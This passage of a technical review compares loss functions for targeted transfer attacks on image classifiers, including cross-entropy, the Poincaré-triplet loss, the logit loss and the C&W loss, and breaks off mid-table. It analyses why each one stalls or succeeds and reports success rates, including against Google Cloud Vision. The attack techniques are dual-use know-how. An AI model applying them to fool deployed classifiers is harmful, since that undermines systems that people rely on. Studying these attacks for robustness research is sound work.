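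$$m = z_t - \log \sum_{i \neq t} e^{z_i}$$

Cross-entropy is then $L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient with respect to the image is $-(1 - p_t)$ times the gradient of $m$. Maximising $m$ directly removes the factor $1 - p_t$, which vanishes as the target probability $p_t$ approaches 1. But with sign updates, normalised momentum, exact arithmetic and the same random draws, the attack would still take the same steps as one using cross-entropy and stall at the same point.

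This equivalence is an inference from the formulas, and neither paper tests it. If it holds in practice, replacing cross-entropy with $m$ should make no difference to targeted success. If the replacement helps, the gradient's size must be affecting the attack somewhere. The remaining possible causes of the stall are the direction of the gradient, rounding errors, and momentum that the code does not normalise.

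### Pushing against the nearest competitor

Cross-entropy mainly raises the target class's score relative to its strongest competitors on the source model, but the strongest competitors on a black-box model may be different. Suppose the target class is sofa and its strongest competitor on the source model is armchair. The attack mainly widens the gap between the sofa and armchair scores, and the black-box model may still classify the image as a dog.

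Subtracting a competitor's weights can also cancel useful features. Take two features, one for upholstery and one for width, and suppose that the weight vectors are (3, 1) for sofa, (3, −1) for armchair and (0, 0) for dog. With armchair at 88% of the push and dog at 12%, cross-entropy moves the features in the direction

$$(3, 1) - 0.88 \cdot (3, -1) - 0.12 \cdot (0, 0) = (0.36,\ 1.88)$$

Raising the sofa logit alone would change upholstery and width in the direction (3, 1). Cross-entropy barely changes upholstery, the strongest evidence for a sofa, because an armchair has it too. It mostly changes width, where the two classes differ. This improves the margin on the source model, but another model may separate sofas from armchairs differently, while both models probably associate upholstery with sofas. This invented example shows how the direction could harm transfer, but it isn't evidence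 that it does.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that keeping the gradient large is not enough. They compared the logit loss with the C&W loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, which uses the difference between the target logit and the strongest other logit. The C&W loss's gradient on the target logit does not shrink as the target probability rises, but the loss lowers only one competing logit at a time. The logit loss, which ignores competitors and also keeps a constant gradient, consistently beat it by a large margin. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes is unnecessary and may prevent the target logit from rising as high as it could.

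According to *Everywhere Attack* (2025), Zeng and colleagues argued in 2023 that suppressing other high-confidence labels as well as the original one improves transfer, and their method, SupHigh, does this. Their argument is compatible with the view that suppressing a competitor hurts transfer, provided the harm comes from concentrating on one competitor rather than from suppressing competitors at all. Pushing against many classes at once largely averages out their individual weight vectors, so features that the target shares with one of them survive.

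Weng and colleagues used temperature scaling, dividing every logit by 5 before the softmax. At 300 iterations, this raised the success rate from 42.7% to 77.8% for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. The improvement fits the explanation based on gradient direction, because the division spreads the push over more competing classes. But the division also makes the gradient shrink more slowly and reduces rounding errors, so it is unclear which of these effects mattered.

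A narrow direction also does not easily explain the flat margin on the source model. With sign updates and normalised momentum, cross-entropy should increase the soft margin directly, yet the measured margin stopped at around 10. The logit loss, which is not designed to increase the margin, kept increasing it throughout the run under the same perturbation bound. Cross-entropy may have got stuck in a poor local optimum, perhaps as the strongest competitor kept changing. The size of the gradient may also have affected the real runs after all.

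### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very small gradient can be rounded to zero. Croce and Hein note that the computed cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero when the probability of a class is close enough to 1. The sign of zero is zero, so the plain update then leaves the pixel unchanged.

They demonstrated the effect by running an untargeted attack for 100 iterations, with full access to the model, on a defended classifier that Atzmon and colleagues built for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the model's decisions, made the attack much more effective.

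Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to targeted attacks in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, including attacks that have already succeeded on the model under attack. They compare the largest possible rounding error with the size of the gradient, which in this case contains the same factor, $1 - p_t$. The smaller this factor, the larger the relative error can be. Their bounds on the rounding error are $2^{-10}$ for 16-bit numbers, $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers and $2^{-52}$ for 64-bit numbers.

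In the three-logit example, these bounds suggest that rounding matters little in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual default for this kind of software. The remaining push is 0.0028. The 32-bit bound is about 0.00000012, or 0.004% of the push, while the 16-bit bound is about 0.001, or 35% of it. This comparison leaves out the gradient of the margin with respect to the image, which is also part of the full formula. In 32-bit arithmetic, the target probability rounds to exactly 1 only when the margin over a single competitor reaches about 17. Weng and colleagues measured an average margin of around 10, well below that, although individual images may have gone higher.

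Yu and colleagues also tested a version of cross-entropy that rescales the logits at every step to minimise the rounding error. They attacked defended models to which they had full access and measured the share of images that each model still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. On the defence by Atzmon and colleagues, the model still classified 79.1% of images correctly under ordinary cross-entropy and 40.1% under the rescaled version. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 defences they tested with the same limit on each pixel's change, the difference was between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points. Severe failures like the one on the Atzmon defence therefore seem to be rare.

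Even these smaller differences may not come from rounding alone. Rescaling the logits changes the relative weights of the competing classes in the gradient, so the gradient's direction would change even in exact arithmetic. Running ordinary cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic would be a cleaner test because it would change only the precision. If rounding causes the stall, the targeted success of transfer attacks should then rise noticeably.

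### Momentum without normalisation

If the code adds gradients to the running sum without dividing each by its norm, large gradients from early in the run outweigh small ones from later.

Suppose a pixel's gradient is +1 in each of the first five iterations, before the source model is fooled, so the running sum reaches +5. The source model then becomes nearly certain of the target class, and the pixel's gradient shrinks to 0.003 of its former size and changes sign, so each new iteration adds −0.003. The sum would need almost 1,700 iterations to change sign. In a 300-iteration run, the pixel therefore keeps moving in its original direction until it reaches the perturbation bound, and stays there. With normalised momentum, five new iterations would cancel the first five if this pixel's share of the total gradient stayed the same.

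In such an attack, most of a long iteration budget would be wasted. The 2020 paper that proposed the Poincaré loss calls this kind of stall "noise curing". The attack would not stop completely, because pixels whose early gradients nearly cancelled out could still change direction. Random resizing would also occasionally produce a copy of the image on which the source model was less certain, and that copy's larger gradient would count for more. The attack would therefore improve quickly at first and then slowly, which would fit the transfer results for cross-entropy.

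The comparison with the C&W loss also suggests that gradient size matters. Zhao and colleagues report that C&W converged slowly and did worse than cross-entropy early in the run, which implies that it did better later. The C&W loss pushes against only one competing class, so its direction is at least as narrow as that of cross-entropy. A later advantage is therefore hard to attribute to direction, but gradient size could explain it, because the C&W gradient does not fade.

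Whether this happened in the published experiments depends on the code. The momentum formula of Zhao and colleagues includes the division by the norm, but their code may not follow it. Weng and colleagues built their attacks on that code, so the close agreement between the two papers on cross-entropy, 42.7% against 42.6% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, is not independent evidence that the stall would occur with a different implementation.

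Running cross-entropy with and without the division, on the same images and with the same random draws, would show how much of the stall the division causes. Neither paper reports this comparison. Another check would be to remove momentum but keep random resizing, so that each step depends only on the sign of the current gradient. If the margin still flattened at around 10, unequal weighting across steps could not be the cause.

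## The Poincaré distance and triplet loss

*Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) proposed a replacement for cross-entropy before Zhao and colleagues ran their 300-iteration experiments. It attributed poor targeted transfer to two defects in cross-entropy. The gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds, which makes successive updates too similar, a problem the paper calls noise curing. Cross-entropy also moves the image towards the target class without deliberately moving it away from its original class.

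### Noise curing

Li and colleagues attribute noise curing to momentum. As new gradients shrink, old ones dominate the running sum and the update stops changing direction. They consider this harmless in an untargeted attack, which only has to keep moving away from the original class. A targeted attack has to find a low point of the loss, and it may miss it if its direction no longer adapts.

Normalised momentum, the standard method, should limit the problem, but Li and colleagues object that equal weights ignore how strong each gradient really was. They also report noise curing in the standard method. Over 20 iterations, averaged over ten images, successive perturbations had a very high cosine similarity towards the end of the run. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

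This is weak evidence, because a running sum produces high similarity late in a run anyway. Even if every gradient had the same length and was at right angles to all the earlier ones, the cosine similarity between the sums after $i$ and $i+1$ iterations would still be $\sqrt{i/(i+1)}$, which is 0.71 between the first and second iterations and 0.97 between the nineteenth and twentieth. Li and colleagues' attack produced less similar perturbations than the standard method, but it changed both the loss and the momentum formula.

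### The Poincaré distance

The Poincaré ball is a model of hyperbolic geometry that fits an infinite space into a ball of radius 1. Distances grow without limit towards the edge, so a point on the edge is infinitely far from every point inside. The distance between two points $u$ and $v$ inside the ball is

$$d(u, v) = \mathrm{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u - v\|_2^2}{(1 - \|u\|_2^2)(1 - \|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

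To turn this into a loss, Li and colleagues need one point for the source model's output and one for the target class. For the output, they divide the logits $z$ by the sum of their absolute values:

$$u = \frac{z}{\sum_j |z_j|}$$

For the target class, they start from the one-hot label $y_t$, a list with 1 in the target's position and 0 everywhere else. This point lies exactly on the edge of the ball, at an infinite distance from $u$. They therefore subtract a small constant, $\xi = 0.0001$, from every entry and replace negative results with zero:

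$$v = \max\{y_t - \xi,\ 0\}, \qquad L_{Po} = d(u, v)$$

The shifted label has 0.9999 in the target's position. Zhao and colleagues give $\xi$ as 0.00001 instead. The smaller constant adds about 2.3 to the distance almost regardless of where $u$ lies, so it barely changes the gradient and hardly affects the attack.

Li and colleagues chose this distance for its gradient. With respect to $u$, the gradient has a length of exactly

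$$\frac{2}{1 - \|u\|_2^2}$$

This is 2 at the centre of the ball and grows without limit towards the edge. According to Li and colleagues, the gradient grows if and only if the output gets closer to the target label. Weng, Luo and Li (2024) still describe the Poincaré distance as a way to adaptively amplify the gradient.

The formula doesn't support the "only if", because the length depends on how far $u$ is from the centre, not on which class it is near. In a three-class model where the first class is the target, logits of 0, 4 and 2 give a gradient length of 4.5. Logits of 10, 4 and 2, which put the target far ahead, give 3.8.

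### What happens with 1,000 classes

With many classes, dividing by the sum of absolute values puts the output close to the centre of the ball, where the gradient hardly grows. If the target logit is 20 and each of the other 999 logits is 1 or −1, the absolute values sum to 1,019, so the target's entry in $u$ is about 0.02 and each of the others is about 0.001 in size. This puts $u$ at a distance of 0.037 from the centre, while the shifted label is at a distance of 0.9999.

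Changing only the target logit gives these values:

| Target logit | Distance of $u$ from the centre | Poincaré distance to the target | Gradient on the target logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 9.91 | −0.00200 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 9.87 | −0.00193 |
| 40 | 0.049 | 9.83 | −0.00186 |

Raising the target logit from 0 to 40 lowers the loss by less than 1%. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in real runs from ResNet-50, where the full Poincaré-triplet loss barely changed apart from a small oscillation.

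The gradient on the target logit shrinks slightly in this example, because a larger logit also increases the sum in the denominator. The target logit would have to reach about 2,400 for the gradient with respect to $u$ to double in length. Even then, the gradient on the target logit would be only about a sixth of its initial value.

Real logits vary more than these, but the squared distance from the centre can never exceed the largest logit's share of the summed absolute values. If the largest logit made up 10% of that sum, the gradient with respect to $u$ would be at most 11% longer than at the centre.

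Near the centre, the Poincaré distance is roughly a constant minus twice the target's share, $2z_t / \sum_j |z_j|$, and its gradient on the target logit is small but steady. The loss therefore avoids the vanishing factor $1 - p_t$ in the cross-entropy gradient, though not through the hyperbolic geometry that Li and colleagues intended.

Their measurements are compatible with this. They computed the pixel gradient on six source models, averaged it over ten images and divided it by its value at the first iteration. Over 20 iterations, it fell with cross-entropy and was "mildly growing" with the Poincaré distance. The pixel gradient also depends on how strongly the logits respond to changes in the pixels, and that response can increase as the image changes. Such an increase is a more likely cause of the growth than the edge of the ball, which the output never approaches.

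### Moving away from the original class

The second part of the loss comes from metric learning, which trains models to place similar examples close together. A triplet loss usually compares three examples, pulling the first towards the second and away from the third. An attacker may have only a few images, so Li and colleagues use the logits of the perturbed image as the first item, the target's one-hot label $y_t$ as the second and the original class's one-hot label $y_o$ as the third:

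$$L_{Trip} = \big[D(z, y_t) - D(z, y_o) + \gamma\big]_+, \qquad D(z, y) = 1 - \frac{|z \cdot y|}{\|z\|_2 \|y\|_2}$$

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero, and the constant $\gamma$ is 0.007. The distance $D$ depends on the angle between the logits and the label, so multiplying all the logits by the same number does not change it.

Because the labels are one-hot, each product $z \cdot y$ is just one logit, and the formula simplifies to

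$$L_{Trip} = \left[\frac{|z_o| - |z_t|}{\|z\|_2} + \gamma\right]_+$$

If both logits are positive, the triplet term becomes zero once the target logit exceeds the original class's logit by $\gamma \|z\|_2$. With one logit at 20 and the rest at 1 or −1, the required lead is only about 0.26. The term therefore acts mainly before the target logit overtakes the original class's logit on the source models. After that, it contributes a gradient only if a random resizing puts the original class's logit back above the target's.

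The full loss adds the two parts, with a small weight $\lambda = 0.01$ on the second:

$$L = L_{Po} + \lambda L_{Trip}$$

For example, if the original class has a logit of 20 and the target class a logit of 1, the triplet term pushes the original class's logit down about a tenth as hard as the Poincaré term pushes the target's logit up.

The Poincaré distance alone made more images transfer to the target class, but it also left more images that the black-box model still classified correctly. Li and colleagues added the triplet term to address this. With it, fewer images kept their original label and slightly more reached the target class.

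### The algorithm and its results at 20 iterations

At each iteration, the attack feeds randomly resized copies of the image to several source models, averages their logits and computes the gradient of the combined loss. It then updates the running sum and the image:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu \cdot g_i + \nabla_x L, \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})$$

Unlike standard MI, this update doesn't divide the gradient by its norm. The effect is small when gradients grow only mildly. If the gradient grew steadily to twice its initial size over 20 iterations, the last gradient would make up 6.7% of the summed sizes, compared with 5% under normalisation.

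Li and colleagues used a bound of 16 and 20 iterations, with the older rule for the step size, which gave steps of 0.8. They took six ordinary networks, three from the Inception family and three ResNets, and attacked five at a time while holding out the sixth as the black-box model. The average targeted success rates were:

| Attack | On the source models together | On the held-out model |
|---|---|---|
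| DI, cross-entropy | 81.2% | 29.1% |
| DI, Poincaré | 85.2% | 35.9% |
| DI, Poincaré and triplet | 88.2% | 38.0% |
| TI, cross-entropy | 80.4% | 30.6% |
| TI, Poincaré | 84.9% | 38.3% |
| TI, Poincaré and triplet | 86.3% | 39.4% |

In the DI version, the Poincaré distance accounts for 6.8 of the 8.9 percentage points gained on held-out models. Some of those 6.8 points may come from the momentum formula. If the cross-entropy attack used standard momentum, as its published form does, the comparison changed both the loss and the momentum.

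These runs seem to have been too short even for the source models. With cross-entropy, the five source models together gave the target label for only about four in five images (middle column). A loss that makes faster early progress has an advantage in such short runs, whatever its final success rate.

On models trained on adversarial examples, the choice of loss mattered less than gradient smoothing. Li and colleagues added three such models to the six ordinary ones and attacked all but the held-out model. With DI, targeted success on the three adversarially trained models ranged from 0.5% to 1.1% with cross-entropy and from 1.2% to 1.5% with the full loss. With TI, which smooths the gradient, it ranged from 6.1% to 13.7% with cross-entropy and from 8.4% to 18.1% with the full loss.

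### The results of longer runs

Zhao and colleagues tested the Poincaré-triplet loss again on the same kind of ensembles, with all three additions and a step size of 2. After 20 iterations, its average success rate was 56.8%, compared with 51.6% for cross-entropy, and it did better on each of the six held-out models. After 100 iterations, it averaged 84.4% to cross-entropy's 87.7% and did worse on all six models, by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points.

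The setup of the attack also made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues' cross-entropy attack reached 51.6% at 20 iterations, compared with 29.1% for Li and colleagues' DI version. Both attacks used the same bound and number of iterations, but Zhao and colleagues combined more additions and took larger steps. The 22.5-point difference is more than twice the gain Li and colleagues got from their new loss. With 100 iterations, cross-entropy succeeded on held-out models more often than it had on Li and colleagues' source models.

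With a single source model, the results depended on the network:

| Source model | Black-box model | Poincaré-triplet, 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations | Cross-entropy, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 18.8% | 34.2% | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 2.9% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
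| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 10.1% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 19.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |

With ResNet-50 as the source, the Poincaré-triplet loss finished ahead of cross-entropy on all three black-box models, but with DenseNet-121 it finished behind on all three. With VGG-16 or Inception-v3, neither loss achieved a success rate above 3.3%. So cross-entropy isn't always better in long runs, despite the reversal on ensembles. The Poincaré-triplet loss still plateaued, gaining at most 1.7 percentage points between iterations 100 and 300 from ResNet-50 and nothing from DenseNet-121.

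The Poincaré-triplet loss did better than cross-entropy on difficult target classes. When the target was the class that ranked last for the clean image, Poincaré-triplet succeeded 38.2% of the time and cross-entropy 25.1%. When the target was the class that ranked second, cross-entropy did better, with 89.9% to Poincaré-triplet's 82.6%.

On Google Cloud Vision the difference was negligible. Out of 100 images, the service returned the target label for eight with Poincaré-triplet and seven with cross-entropy. The original label disappeared from the results for 44 images with Poincaré-triplet and 51 with cross-entropy, although the triplet term is meant to move images away from their original class. The sample is small, but a term that switches off once the source models predict the target is unlikely to help much here.

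### Does the attack overshoot?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak results on ensembles to overshooting. They argue that the Poincaré-triplet loss keeps increasing the gradient, which makes the steps too large and carries the image past the minima of the loss. They expect this to be worse when the source models have diverse architectures, because the combined loss surface is then less smooth. In their test on such an ensemble, Poincaré-triplet did worse than cross-entropy on some black-box models. The explanation appears in the final version of their paper but not in the May 2021 draft's discussion of loss functions.

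The sign update fixes the step size at 2 in these attacks, so a larger gradient can't lengthen the steps. Larger steps also did slightly better with all three losses, which suggests that large steps weren't the problem.

Gradient size could still matter through momentum, but only if Zhao and colleagues' code leaves out the division by the norm that their formula includes. Public implementations differ. THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.tta*, from a library by a Tsinghua University group, implements the same three losses and adds raw gradients to the running sum. The momentum attack in another library, adversarial-attacks-pytorch, first divides each gradient by its mean absolute value. The THU-ML code is a separate implementation, so it doesn't show whether Zhao and colleagues divided by the norm in their experiments.

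Even if the attack used raw gradients, their growth would not naturally cause overshooting. Larger recent gradients would outweigh older ones sooner, so the attack would turn more quickly when the gradient changed direction. It might instead follow individual random resizings too closely, because the older gradients would do less to average them out.

The THU-ML code also leaves out the "1 −" in the angular distance $D$, which reverses the triplet term. Once the target class overtakes the original class, the term pushes the image back towards the original class. In the example with a target logit of 20, this cancels about a tenth of the Poincaré term's push on the target logit. Results from this code may therefore understate what the published loss can do.

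The direction of the gradient may also help explain the plateau. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves $u$ unchanged, so it can't lower the Poincaré loss. As the target logit rises, the loss increasingly pushes the other logits towards zero. In the example with a target logit of 0, the loss doesn't push the others at all. At a target logit of 20, the pushes on the other 999 logits add up to 20 times the push on the target. About half of those logits might be negative, and raising them towards zero doesn't make the target class more likely.

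This could explain why the attack improves quickly and then levels off, but it is only an inference from the formula. It also doesn't explain why the loss does better than cross-entropy when the source model is ResNet-50 but worse when it is DenseNet-121.

One experiment by Zhao and colleagues helps to separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its size. They started from random noise, let the perturbation grow as large as possible and removed momentum, which had hurt transfer in this setting. Across 4,000 images made on ResNet-50, the Poincaré-triplet loss reached 88.1% on DenseNet-121 and 67.8% on VGG-16, compared with 69.3% and 54.1% for cross-entropy. If they kept the sign update, each step depended only on the signs of the current gradient, so a larger gradient could have helped only by avoiding rounding errors. Most of the advantage therefore probably came from the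 gradient's direction.

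## The logit loss

Zhao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a simpler loss, the negative of the target class's logit:

$$L_{Logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{Logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

The gradient of the logit loss with respect to the target logit, unlike that of cross-entropy, is the same whether the source model gives the target class a probability of 1% or 99.99%. The loss also has no minimum, since raising the target logit from 40 to 41 lowers it by as much as raising the logit from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that attacking logits was an old idea but say that nobody had recognised how well it works for targeted transfer.

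"On Success and Simplicity: A Second Look at Transferable Targeted Attacks" credits the logit loss's success to its constant gradient with respect to the target logit. In attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 images, the target logit kept rising and ended very high, while the pixel gradient stayed relatively large. But the sign update ignores the gradient's size, so its direction may matter more. The loss's gradient with respect to the features is $-W_t$, so the attack moves them straight along the target's weight vector, without subtracting the weight vectors of competing classes.

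A loss without a lower limit can be hard to combine with other terms. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) added a term that rewards similar features in the whole image and in a part of it, and found only a small improvement when the main loss was the logit loss. The paper attributes this to the logit loss being able to grow without limit, while the similarity cannot. The gradients offer a more direct explanation, because the attack follows them and not the loss values. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit fades during the run, which gives the added term more influence late in the run, but the gradient of the logit loss does not fade.

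### What the loss ignores

The logit loss includes only the target class's logit, so the attack does nothing to stop other logits from rising too. In the earlier example with two features, upholstery and width, the weight vectors were (3, 1) for sofa, (3, −1) for armchair and (0, 0) for dog. Moving the features one unit in the direction of the sofa vector raises the sofa logit by 3.16 and the armchair logit by 2.53, and leaves the dog logit unchanged. The sofa logit therefore gains 3.16 relative to dog but only 0.63 relative to armchair.

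Weng and colleagues observed this in real runs on ResNet-50, where the logit loss also raised the logits of other classes considerably over the iterations. However, they plotted only the two strongest competitors, and the other classes can't all have risen too. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) found that a classifier's logits almost always sum to nearly zero, for both clean and adversarial images. So if a 1,000-class model's target logit rises by 40 and the logits of ten related classes rise by 10 each, the other 989 must fall by about 0.14 on average.

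This balance gives the loss a second meaning. If the $N$ logits sum to exactly zero, then

$$z_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} (z_t - z_j)$$

Raising the target logit is then the same as raising the target's average lead over all classes. Every class gets equal weight, while cross-entropy concentrates on the strongest few. (The logit loss is also roughly what cross-entropy becomes when the attacker divides all the logits by a large constant, as the next section explains.)

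### Results from one source model

Zhao and colleagues tested the logit loss with MI, TI and DI on every pairing of their four networks:

| Source model | Black-box model | Logit, 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations | Cross-entropy, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
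| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% | 4.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 17.2% | 39.7% | 43.7% | 19.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 13.5% | 35.3% | 38.7% | 10.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 3.3% | 8.7% | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 3.6% | 11.7% | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
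| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% |

In attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit loss led cross-entropy by only 2.4 percentage points at 20 iterations, but by 29.9 at 300. Compared with a 20-iteration cross-entropy attack, switching only the loss adds 2.4 points, and extending only the run to 300 iterations adds 15.7. Making both changes adds 45.6 points, so more than half of that gain depends on combining them.

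With cross-entropy, VGG-16 was almost useless as a source at any number of iterations, but with the logit loss its success rate on DenseNet-121 rose to 13.2%. Its poor results were therefore partly due to cross-entropy, although VGG-16 remains a much weaker source than ResNet-50. The logit loss helped far less when Inception-v3 was the source. After 100 iterations, the success rate on ResNet-50 was 1.6% with the logit loss, slightly below the 2.1% with cross-entropy.

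Weng and colleagues used the same code, averaged five runs, and got nearly the same results, with success rates of 71.8% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 62.4% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. *Everywhere Attack* added the transformer Swin as a black-box model and ran each attack for 200 iterations. From ResNet-50 to Swin, the logit loss succeeded on 13.4% of images and cross-entropy on 5.2%. From DenseNet-121 to Swin, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. The logit loss's advantage therefore extends beyond convolutional networks, though most of the attacks on Swin fail.

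With several source models, the logit loss's advantage depends on how closely they resemble the black-box model. In Zhao and colleagues' easy test with five related source networks, the two losses were nearly equal after 100 iterations, at 88.1% for the logit loss and 87.7% for cross-entropy. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, used the four standard networks, with three as sources and the fourth held out as the black-box model. After 200 iterations, the logit loss averaged 65.0% and cross-entropy 58.0%. The gap was widest when ResNet-50 was held out, at 68.8% to 53.5%.

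### Confidence on the source and black-box models

Zhao and colleagues compared the two losses by plotting the target class's probability and its rank among all 1,000 classes over 300 iterations, on both the source model and a black-box model. On the source model, both attacks moved the target to first place with a probability near 100%. The difference appeared only on the black-box model, where the logit loss gave the target a much higher probability and a much better rank.

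The curves on the source model look alike because the target's probability barely changes once its logit is far ahead. Suppose the target's logit starts 5 behind that of its only serious competitor on both the source model and the black-box model. On the source model, cross-entropy brings the target to a lead of 10 and the logit loss brings it to a lead of 30. Both leads give a probability above 99.99%. If 30% of each gain carries over to the black-box model, the cross-entropy attack's gain of 15 becomes 4.5, which leaves the target 0.5 behind with a probability of 38%. The logit attack's gain of 35 becomes 10.5, which puts the target 5.5 ahead with a probability of 99.6%.

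These numbers are invented to illustrate how a lead that looks excessive on the source model can determine whether the attack succeeds on another model. In practice, the share of the lead that carries over probably varies between images and during a run.

The targeted success rate counts all failures the same, whether the target class ranks second or 500th. The logit loss also improved the target's rank, so its advantage is not limited to a few images that cross-entropy had left just short of success.

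### The Carlini–Wagner loss

The full formula of the C&W loss includes a limit on the target's lead over its strongest competitor:

$$L_{CW} = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\ -K\Big\}$$

Once the lead exceeds the constant $K$, the loss stops changing, so its gradient is zero. With $K = 0$, this happens as soon as the source model predicts the target class, which is too early for a transfer attack.

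In the May 2021 draft of their paper, Zhao and colleagues reported that the C&W loss did 20% worse on average than the logit loss with ResNet-50 as the source. They did not say whether they meant percentage points or a relative difference. The final version replaces this number with plots of success over the run for several values of $K$, and the logit loss does better at every value.

The choice of $K$ can't explain the result, since removing the limit altogether worked about as well as the better values of $K$. Zhao and colleagues found that raising $K$ helped up to a point and then hurt, which is odd because a $K$ too large for the attack to reach should have the same effect as no limit. Random variation between runs might account for the drop, or the code might use $K$ differently from the standard formula.

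### The cost of suppressing other classes

Zhao and colleagues argue that C&W is weak because suppressing other classes holds back the target logit, but they did not test this directly. Their plots show the target logit for cross-entropy, Poincaré-triplet and the logit loss, but not for C&W.

For the features, geometry confirms that suppression has a cost. The direction $W_t$ raises the target logit faster than any other direction of the same length, so every deviation from it costs some target logit. The sofa example shows how much. Each row below gives the change in the logits for one unit of movement, with armchair as the strongest competitor:

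| Rule | Direction | Sofa | Armchair | Sofa's gain over armchair | Sofa's gain over dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | (3, 1) | +3.16 | +2.53 | 0.63 | 3.16 |
| Cross-entropy | (0.36, 1.88) | +1.55 | −0.42 | 1.96 | 1.55 |
| C&W | (0, 2) | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

C&W gains the most on armchair and the least on dog. The logit loss gains about three times as much on dog as C&W does. If the black-box model still classifies the image as a dog, the attack's success depends on the gain over that class.

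Some forms of suppression may still help transfer, because Zeng and colleagues found two ways in which ignoring the other classes can cause failures. First, the black-box model may still give the original class a high probability. One attack on a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, aimed for the class "church" and cut the probability of "bulbul" on ResNet-50 from 96% to zero, but Inception-v3 still gave "bulbul" 87%. Second, classes that have high probabilities on the source model after the attack tend to have higher probabilities on other models too.

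They therefore changed the logit loss in two steps. For the first 150 of 200 iterations, the attack also pushes down the original class's logit $z_o$, with a fifth of the weight:

$$L = -(z_t - 0.2\, z_o)$$

For the last 50 iterations, the attack also suppresses the ten most probable other classes. Like Zhao and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues worry that this could weaken the target too, because these classes often resemble it. If the target is a bulbul, for example, they may include other birds, such as the jay. The attack therefore uses only the part of the suppressing gradient that is at right angles to the main gradient.

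In the sofa example, subtracting half of the whole armchair vector gives the direction (1.5, 1.5), which raises sofa by 2.83 and armchair by 1.41. Subtracting half of only the part at right angles to the sofa vector, (0.6, −1.8), gives (2.7, 1.9), which raises sofa by 3.03 and armchair by 1.88. The second method raises the target logit more but suppresses the competitor less. The real attack uses pixel gradients and then takes the sign, which distorts the direction, so the separation is only approximate.

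With both changes, the targeted success rate of attacks using ResNet-50 as the source model rose from 70.0% to 74.9% on DenseNet-121, from 61.9% to 63.5% on VGG-16 and from 9.1% to 9.6% on Inception-v3. With DenseNet-121 as the source, success on ResNet-50 rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. With VGG-16 or Inception-v3 as the source, the changes affected success by at most one percentage point. These results combine both changes, so they don't show whether the gains came from suppressing the original class or the other ten.

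Weng and colleagues' results with scaled logits also count against a general rule that pushing competitors down hurts transfer. Cross-entropy with every logit divided by 5 still pushes competitors down, yet it beat the logit loss from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (77.8% to 71.8%), though it lost from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 (7.8% to 13.9%). These results fit the earlier suggestion that the harm comes from concentrating on one close competitor. The gains from milder suppression are small compared with the roughly 30-point gap between the logit loss and ordinary cross-entropy.

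### Attacks that train a model for each target class

Before these results, the strongest targeted transfer attacks needed extra data and a separate model for each target class. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) describes TTP, a generator network trained to perturb any image so that the source model's output resembles its output for real photographs of the target class. The feature distribution attack (FDA) trains small classifiers on the source model's inner layers to recognise the target class, then changes the image until they detect that class in it.

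TTP used 50,000 ordinary images, 1,300 images of the target class and 20 passes through the ordinary images for each generator. Running the full benchmark, with its many target classes, would take up to 1,000 generators per source model, so researchers have compared it with the logit loss on only ten classes. Zhao and colleagues used ResNet-50 as a single source and then an ensemble of four ResNets:

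| Bound | Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Ensemble to DenseNet-121 | Ensemble to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
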